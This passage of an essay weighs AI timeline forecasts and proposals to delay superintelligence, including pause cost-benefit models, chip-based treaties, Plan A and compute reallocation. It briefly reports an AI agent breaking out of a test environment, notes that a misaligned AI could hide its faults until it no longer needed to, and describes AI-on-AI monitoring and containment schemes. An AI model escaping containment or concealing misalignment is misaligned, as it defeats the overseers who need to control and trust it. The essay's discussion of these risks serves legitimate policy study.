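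Chalmers's forecast is the most cautious. When he argued in 2010 that human-level AI would come "before long", he meant within centuries. He chose such a long period to be conservative, since most people who expected a singularity spoke of decades. Personally, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He considered software the main bottleneck and thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide.

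Like his argument for an explosion, the forecast holds only if no defeater intervenes. The Samotsvety forecasters instead allowed for possible wars and catastrophes in their probabilities, and thought AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely if there were no conflict over Taiwan. The two kinds of forecast are not directly comparable. A government considering a pause needs the kind that assumes no defeaters, because the pause would itself be one.

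### Agreement on 2028, disagreement about all work

Researchers can test new software within hours, but robots have to be built and have to work in real kitchens and hospitals. Even in office jobs, employers may not use AI until years after it can do the work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and then a 50% chance that at least another ten years will pass before AI actually does half of them.

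Suppose that two forecasters agree that AI will fully automate AI research in 2028. They also agree that a billion capable robots would be enough to do all the world's manual work, and that manual work will be the last to go. All the figures here are invented:

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | 2028 | 2028 |
| The first million robots that can do any manual job | 2031 | 2045 |
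| Time for the number of robots to double | 1 year | 3 years |
| A billion such robots at work | 2041 | 2075 |

The first forecaster thinks the returns ratio will stay above 1, so automated researchers will soon produce superintelligence, which will solve robotics in three years. The second thinks the ratio will be below 1, so the burst of progress will slow and robotics will have to wait for slow real-world trials. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings. The second forecaster allows three years for each doubling, because past industries needed time to build factories, open mines and train staff, and customers and regulators will hesitate.

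The two forecasters' final dates are 34 years apart. Their disagreement about the strength of the feedback loop accounts for 14 of those years, and their disagreement about how quickly robots will be built and accepted accounts for the other 20. If the first forecaster dated when robots could do all manual work, and the second dated when robots were actually doing it, the gap would grow to 44 years without any further disagreement.

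Full automation of AI research in 2028 would match both forecasts, so an observer would learn little from it about 2041 or 2075. They would learn more from the pace of AI progress in 2029 and the number of robots that factories shipped once a good design existed.

### Who has been closer so far?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. What they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Todd also scored his own forecasts, most of which he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and several were much too low.

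| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of programming task that AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
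| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's. He says events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, making that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

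A machine solved the mathematics problem less than two years after the researchers made their forecast, and 28 years before the date they gave. That date also conflicted with their other answers. The same survey put machines that can do every task in 2042, twelve years before machines that can solve such a problem. Different subsets of people answered the two questions, but the conflict still suggests that few respondents had a detailed idea of how AI would reach the later milestones.

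"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts in a separate survey about 2025 were close. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 on a cybersecurity test.

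The misses in Todd's table are also less independent than they look. He attributes many of his own to the mistaken expectation that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend. A forecaster who made that mistake would guess too low on mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so the five rows are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to five.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. The long forecasts are mostly about machines taking over ordinary work, so this result is at least as relevant to them as a mathematics score. People who expected slow economic change have not been wrong so far, even though those who expected fast progress have been closer on what AI can do.

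Eighteen months of results cannot directly test a forecast of 2098 for all occupations, because someone who forecast 2045 would also have expected most people to be still at work in 2026. But the results can undermine the reasons behind a forecast. Researchers who misjudged mathematics so badly may have misjudged other work too, so their date for all occupations deserves less trust than it seemed to in 2024. The true date is not necessarily much earlier, because nursing and plumbing have no equivalent of the automatic proof-checking that helps AI learn mathematics.

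The survey's date for all tasks moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years, but that is not a reason to expect the next revision to be earlier too. A forecaster who knew it would be should make it now, and revisions do not always move dates earlier. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, every tracked forecaster who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, but in 2025 only Todd did.

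None of these groups has a track record on forecasts that look as far ahead as the ones in dispute. Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions that resolved within twelve months, and company leaders have done well at predicting a year or so ahead. Among the multi-decade forecasts old enough to check, Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of full automation within twenty years was too early, whereas the forecasts in Todd's table were too late.

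## Would a delay be worth its cost?

Superintelligence might cure diseases as well as cause disasters, and a delay would postpone both. A delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of disaster enough to make up for the benefits lost in the meantime. Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive does not settle whether anyone should try to delay it.

### The case for delay

The argument has three premises:

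1. Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction.
2. Some kinds of work would make that less likely, and they take time.
3. People would do enough of that work in the time gained.

The first premise usually rests on the fear that AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to stop it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) put the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. This estimate is weak evidence, because researchers' forecasts about mathematics turned out to be badly wrong. But the argument does not need a precise figure, and a few per cent may be enough.

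For the other two premises, Grace lists what can happen in a year. Safety researchers get another year's results. Governments that could not cooperate before may become able to, because politics changes often. Public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic spread, so a one-year delay might lead to several more years of delay. Each year also contains eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that has to go to useful work. Grace suspects that a slowdown would last longer than a year or two, since regulation and public distaste have often caused much longer delays.

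None of this shows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. It would not reduce it at all if companies spent the year stockpiling chips and nobody studied safety. Grace tentatively favours slowing AI but "could go either way". Her main objection is that people who were willing to attempt a perfectly safe superintelligence had dismissed slower progress as too ambitious.

Some people have dismissed a delay because regulators do not understand advanced AI. Grace replies that slowing an activity takes much less understanding than steering it, and that rules written by people who understand little about an activity routinely slow it down. Her argument holds for slowing AI in general, but a badly aimed rule might hold back medical software without affecting the dangerous research.

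### Could a delay make things worse?

During a pause in training, companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, someone could put all of these to use at once, and society would have had no practice with systems of intermediate capability. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this "overhang" among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire.

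The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers and how it ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research on algorithms. Governments could lift a narrower pause in steps, and investors would have less reason to buy chips that nobody may use for training. The safety work done during the pause would still exist after a jump in capabilities, so an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the jump adds more danger than that work removed.

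Another objection is that careful developers will stop and careless ones will overtake them. Grace answers with a model of two developers in which unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. One developer puts all its effort into speed but benefits from half of the other's safety work. With these numbers, the careful developer should put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first. This result depends on the rival using the safety work. Grace calls the model flawed and claims only that the case for racing is not obvious.

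Bostrom worries that a body strong enough to enforce a delay everywhere could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security would move AI development into the military, where fewer people could oversee it. But a race also concentrates power in whoever wins it. Some delays need no enforcement, since a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions and resume development when a rival caught up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, though he notes that current leads last only a few months.

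Enforcement also gets harder with time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. Training gets cheaper every year, and once a university's computers can produce a dangerous system, only very intrusive policing could enforce the agreement. *Introducing Plan A* therefore supports a delay of decades at most. The worry about concentrated power is a much stronger argument against a fifty-year delay than against a five-year one.

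A pause might also never end. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge could always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, and that they or their successors could postpone every deadline. Grace finds a permanent halt so far-fetched that she struggles to see the reasoning. Such a halt would require every capable country to keep refusing something valuable, which is unlikely without the kind of global enforcement that Bostrom fears.

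### Counting the dead on both sides

The most obvious drawback of delay is that people would keep dying, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a dangerous operation. Refusing is also dangerous, and waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if one is likely to arrive in time.

Suppose that a successful superintelligence would immediately end all deaths, that a failed one would kill everybody, and that only people now alive count. About 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. Each percentage point the delay takes off the risk of extinction would save, on average, 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save more people than it loses if it cut the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

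The exact figure falls as the starting risk rises, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway:

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Cut needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.61 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% should therefore accept a year's delay even if safety research is going slowly, but at 1% the delay is worthwhile only if research makes extraordinary progress that year. Much of the disagreement about delay comes from different estimates of this initial risk.

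The answer also depends on what superintelligence could do and on who counts. This table ignores the small correction for people who would have died anyway:

| Assumption | Cut needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends all deaths | 0.75 points |
| It ends half of them | 0.38 points |
| It gives everyone ten more years of life | 0.15 points |
| It gives everyone 1,400 more years, but each added year is worth less than the last | 0.6 points |
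| It ends all deaths, and survival would mean 100 future people for each one now alive | 0.0075 points |

In the third row, each person who dies during the wait loses ten years, while each victim of a catastrophe loses about fifty (the forty they could already expect plus the extra ten). In the fourth row, a life's value is the logarithm of its total length, and people who die during the wait are assumed to be 70 and everyone else 30. This changes the answer little because both groups lose a future of the same length, but the last row changes it a hundredfold.

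Delaying superintelligence by a year would delay every cure by a year, even if slow medical trials meant that cures arrived ten years after superintelligence. A delay would do less harm if the cures could come some other way. Grace thinks that existing kinds of AI, applied to medicine, could do a lot for longevity. The AI Futures Project's plan would hold AI near the level of the best human minds for about ten years and use it on disease as well as on safety, and Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario with cures for cancer by 2035. If the plan worked, far fewer people would die because of a pause, but it would require people to control millions of genius-level systems whose goals they do not yet trust.

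### How long would Bostrom wait?

Bostrom's paper first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40.

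The 1,400 years drive this result. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. If the value of a life rose only with the square root of the years remaining, it would be 83%. The more important restriction is that waiting is not an option, so Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year and calculates the best time to launch:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
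|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The model applies the break-even test continuously. Under it, waiting is best as long as safety work saves more expected years of life than the delay loses, and launching is best once it no longer does. The wait is long when the risk is high and safety work progresses slowly, since waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress and can end soon if progress is fast.

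Bostrom's figures make these waits too short even on his own ethical assumptions. His equations convert an average remaining life of 40 years into a constant death rate of one person in 40 each year. The real rate is about one in 130, because the world's population is young and most deaths come late in life. Using the real rate lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even at 1% a year the best wait is more than eight years. If the starting risk is 5% and safety improves at the same rate, launching at once is still best.

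The eight-month figure also depends on values. If people care 3% less about each later year, it becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If, on top of that, each added year is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best delay rises to 1.1 years.

### Is it better to pause late?

Because no superintelligence exists today, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a company has AGI, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. An early pause would use up limited patience while safety research is progressing slowly. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

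His model of this assumes that risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI exists and at 25% a year for the next year. In the scenarios he tries, the rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years and to 2% after that. The best pause is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when he assumed the rate would drop. The model shows what would follow from a windfall but provides no evidence that there will be one.

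It also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so a company could study its finished system for a year at no risk. The agent that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 is a reason to doubt that, and a company that used the system to do its AI research would already be taking much of the risk before release. A late pause also works only if the people in charge recognise when to stop and are able to. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that there might be little warning if each improvement in AI is large.

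The argument is therefore more about when to pause than whether to. It is also a weaker objection to pausing now than it was to pausing in 2022. If the AI Futures Project is right that automated researchers will probably arrive in 2027, today's systems closely resemble the ones that matter, and a pause starting now would already be late in Bostrom's sense.

### Who counts?

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who might ever live, including the vast populations that could settle other galaxies. Those galaxies will last for billions of years, so a year's delay would waste less than a billionth of the possible future, while a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction would waste, on average, a hundredth of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

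The 2026 paper counts only people alive today, for whom a ten-million-year delay is the same as a permanent ban. This is consistent with the earlier paper, which accepted that anyone who cares only about existing people has to balance speed against safety. The delay worth accepting ranges from months to millions of years, depending almost entirely on whether people who do not yet exist count.

Even if we count them, delay is risky because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these other dangers against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If war, engineered diseases and other such dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them, then a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is far more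 than the 0.0075 points in the table above, but much less than 0.75. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and found that selfish decision-makers should accept even more.

Most of the criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerned its decision to count only existing people. Jan Kulveit argued that, besides years of good life for themselves, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom's calculations leave most of this out. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete ethics, but that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The critics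 are right about the omission, but its size is hard to judge, because people say they care about humanity's future and spend rather little on it.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his 97% cut-off can also stand for the share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then pass his test. Few people would accept that, which suggests that adding up expected years misses something about how death and survival are distributed. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing, and calls rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

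### Jones on wealth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones, whose equation underlies the models of AI improving AI, asks how much risk greater wealth would justify. One model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that using AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. People should keep using it as long as the growth rate divided by the risk, here 10, is higher than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For an average American that value is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The value rises as people get richer and have more to lose, and they should stop using AI when the value reaches 10.

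How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra money adds less to their well-being as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being can't rise above a certain level however rich people become. At the same yearly risk, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start at all, for either value of γ.

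A second model has a single risk at the start and gives the highest level worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle column is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and with a γ of 2 or 3 it justifies barely more risk than fast growth does. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies much more, so the case for accepting a large risk depends far more on medicine than on wealth. The benefit of longer life is not capped the way the benefit of more money is, and Jones points out that longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

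Jones also tries giving more weight to the future. With infinite consumption but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls to about 3% if γ is 2 and 1% if γ is 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This seems to reverse the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste* because people in Jones's model have to use the AI now or never. If they could wait, later generations would get the longer lives anyway, and only those who died during the wait would miss out.

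Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include a pause in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the original pause results. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice for some settings of the model.

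## How would the main proposals for delay work?

A workable proposal has to specify what people must stop doing, who will make them stop, and when they may start again. The two best-known public appeals for delay specified only some of these.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter included no way to measure how powerful a system was, and no leading laboratory paused.

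In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Unlike the letter, the statement included conditions for ending the ban, but it did not specify which experiments or computers a government would have to shut down, or how close to superintelligence a company could get. If automated researchers can get from SAR to superintelligence within months, a law that forbids only the final step may take effect too late.

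### A halt enforced through chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI tried to fill in the missing details by drafting a treaty for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using the AI they already had.

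The central rule concerns how many operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could retrain some existing models from scratch. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

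To enforce the rule, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the group reaches 10^22 operations in about a week but needs two years to reach 10^24. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the upper threshold much more than the lower one.

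The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would gradually make the thresholds meaningless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

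The signatories would therefore ban research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade inspection. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses would be exempt. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

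A council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit other powerful states. Members would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against a country that stayed outside or cheated, and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. The halt could end once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. The proposal doesn't include a test for any of these conditions, so the council would have to decide when they were met.

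Scher and colleagues wanted their draft treaty to halt AI development before anyone had trained an AI that could do a large part of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. By August 2026, Claude was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under human supervision. A version of the treaty signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls.

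### A cap with no planned end

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls for a longer halt. In *Close the Gates* (2024), he argues that people should not build general AI that surpasses human experts, "Not now, perhaps not ever." He proposes an indefinite limit on the total compute used to train any one neural network, and a second limit on how fast the network may run.

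The speed limit addresses a danger that a training limit would miss. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 keeps up with human reading and writing when it runs at 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. A model no smarter than a person but a thousand times as fast could do a year of that person's work in about nine hours. But a limit on each network would not by itself prevent a company from running a thousand slower copies in parallel, which would produce much the same result for work that divides easily.

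A compute cap holds AI back only if AI needs more compute to advance. Aguirre listed fifteen human abilities that models lacked or had only weakly in 2024, and guessed how researchers might supply each one. He gave a 95% chance that larger models or known techniques would be enough for planning, and an 80% chance for originality. If known techniques are enough, people could also combine them more cleverly without using more compute, so his guesses support acting soon more strongly than they support a cap on compute alone.

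A fixed cap on compute can quickly go out of date. Aguirre suggested that about 10^25 operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons much better than GPT-4 and took less than half as many operations to train. A lasting cap would have to fall as algorithms improved, unless governments also restricted research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft would. It would also have to count the compute used to train any older model that a developer built on, because starting from an existing model saves much of the compute.

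Aguirre expects global coordination to be difficult but possible, and he thinks people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI below the limit. If a benefit required a superhuman system, humanity could still decide together to build one carefully. The halt in the MIRI draft ends when researchers succeed, whereas Aguirre's limit stays in place until people find a good reason to lift it.

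Another way to hold AI at a given level is to change the chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause of about ten years, including William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, who explained it to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are of little practical use for training. Manufacturers could also design them to run only approved models. Inspectors would have less to check, since a company could not secretly switch such a chip to training. A rule about new chips would not by itself cover the training chips already in data centres.

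### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants development to continue under supervision. In July 2026 it published its plan, *AI 2040*, as a story, the format it had used for *AI 2027*. In the story, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends adopting the plan and predicts that the consequences in the story would follow. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

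80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, sets out four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments prohibit an intelligence explosion driven by automated research, so that AI improves every year at a more ordinary pace.
- **Publish the research.** Companies reveal how they design and train their models. Conversations with customers stay private.
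- **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach about the same level, so nobody has an overwhelming lead.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has built since it began.

The last principle deals with the overhang. Kokotajlo expects that a race restarted after some years of delay could have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, and would go correspondingly faster. Each government would therefore hold kill switches for its rival's new data centres. Alternatively, the two could build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's without bombing its territory or killing anyone. Either arrangement would take away the extra chips but not the better algorithms, which companies would have published by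 then, so a race that restarted in 2036 would still be faster than one in 2029.

The story has these stages, which ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news report, and Astral Codex Ten describe:

| Years | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop developing new models. People keep using existing ones. |
| 2030 | Most other countries join. Without the deal, AI would have taken over AI research this year. |
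| Early 2030s | Companies train new models below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise together. |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. |
| 2035–2039 | People and AIs work on alignment. |
| 2040 | Governments give trusted AIs control of some critical systems, and the AIs then build superintelligence. |

Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, without a world regulator. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The post, whose author also wrote some of the text of Plan A, compares this to American laws on medicines such as Xanax. The comparison fits registration and inspection but not the kill switches, because medicine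 laws do not let a rival government shut down a country's pharmacies.

The plan depends on the long pause in the 2030s. Governments would keep the expert-level AIs in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, so they would not need to trust the AIs completely. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would first use the expert-level AIs to develop honest, cooperative AIs, and would then set vast numbers of those to work on aligning superintelligence.

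Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in ten years without help from AI. He finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with a billion trustworthy AI researchers that think a hundred times as fast as people. The hardest step may be getting the first trustworthy AI researchers, because a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it no longer had to. If the work failed, the pause could continue past 2040.

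### Very fast growth during a slowdown

Plan A would slow the development of more capable AI but let the economy grow faster than any economy ever has. According to 80,000 Hours, growth in the plan's scenario reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments then use a cap-and-trade system for compute to limit it to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* economic model, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

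The cap on growth is meant to preserve the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, giving China a strong reason to abandon the deal. The two governments would also confine the fastest growth to special zones that both could monitor.

People who lost their jobs would live on a "citizen's dividend", which in the story rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. Paying the later amount to about 340 million Americans would take more than $500 trillion a year, or over 15 times the size of the present American economy. These numbers depend on AIs and robots multiplying very quickly. If robots spread slowly, as many long forecasts assume, growth would be much lower. That would also weaken one argument for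 the plan, Astral Codex Ten's claim that the surplus would be large enough to satisfy nearly everyone, including people who now oppose any slowdown.

The plan's proponents gave a 5–20% chance that governments would adopt it or something like it. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments did so, though he considers loss of control more likely than not if the race continues. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of the chance of adoption, according to Lawfare's introduction to a later podcast with him.

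The story's dates have also become a problem, because the same group now expects SAR in 2027. In the story, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, a year before AI would have taken over AI research. If the new forecast is right, a 2029 deal would come about two years after the feedback loop could start running without people, and perhaps after superintelligence. The principles could still apply to an earlier deal, but governments would have far less time to negotiate it and prepare the inspections.

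### An AI that holds back other AIs

Treaties last only as long as governments want them to, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a machine might enforce a delay instead. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would protect people from dangerous uses of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and would prevent a singularity either forever or until humanity understood how to bring one about safely. Goertzel presented the proposal as one plausible way Chalmers's argument could fail, because people would choose not to build anything stronger.

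The obvious objection is that building the Nanny requires much of what it is supposed to delay. Its makers would have to create a general AI more capable than people. Such a system would probably rank above SAR on the AI Futures Project's scale, so it could do AI research and start Good's feedback loop. They would have to design it not to improve itself for as long as the delay lasted, even if they could no longer overrule it. That is a large part of the alignment problem, which a delay is meant to give people time to solve. If they got its goals slightly wrong, they would have given a misaligned AI the means to watch everyone on Earth.

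A Nanny therefore could not postpone the first superhuman AI, only the stronger ones that might follow. This could still help if a mildly superhuman system is much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one. Nobody knows whether it is, but Plan A relies on a similar hope. At the end of Astral Codex Ten's account, governments give the final say over nuclear weapons to AIs they are certain are aligned, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. The AIs could then hold back superintelligence for longer, until 2100 if they thought that necessary.

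In effect, Plan A ends with a kind of Nanny, but people would enforce the delay themselves for about the first ten years, when they had the least reason to trust the AIs. This answers part of the objection, though the final transfer of power would still be very hard to reverse if people had misjudged the AIs.

### Moving compute from research to customers

These designs all need either international cooperation or a machine that does not exist. A proposal from November 2026 is more modest, and a single company could start on it alone. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have AI companies publish how they use their compute, let independent auditors check the figures, and then shift compute away from making AI more capable. They illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

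| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into these groups. Any research that improved capabilities would count towards the limited share, even if it also made AI safer. This rule would make it harder for a company to pass off ordinary research as safety work. It would also give researchers a reason to avoid safety work that improves their models, and some of that work may be valuable.

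Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15%, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. Because the cap is a share of the total, the amount of research it permits grows as the company adds chips. A company that went from 64% to 15% would return to its old amount of capabilities research once it had a little over four times as many chips.

The company would apply the cap at first, and a regulator might later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the proposal's website, suggests a disclosure every two weeks that includes descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects the company had classed as not improving capabilities. Companies would publish these disclosures where false statements carry legal penalties, such as in their financial reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational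 Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every other way of pacing AI also needs such disclosures, since a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule.

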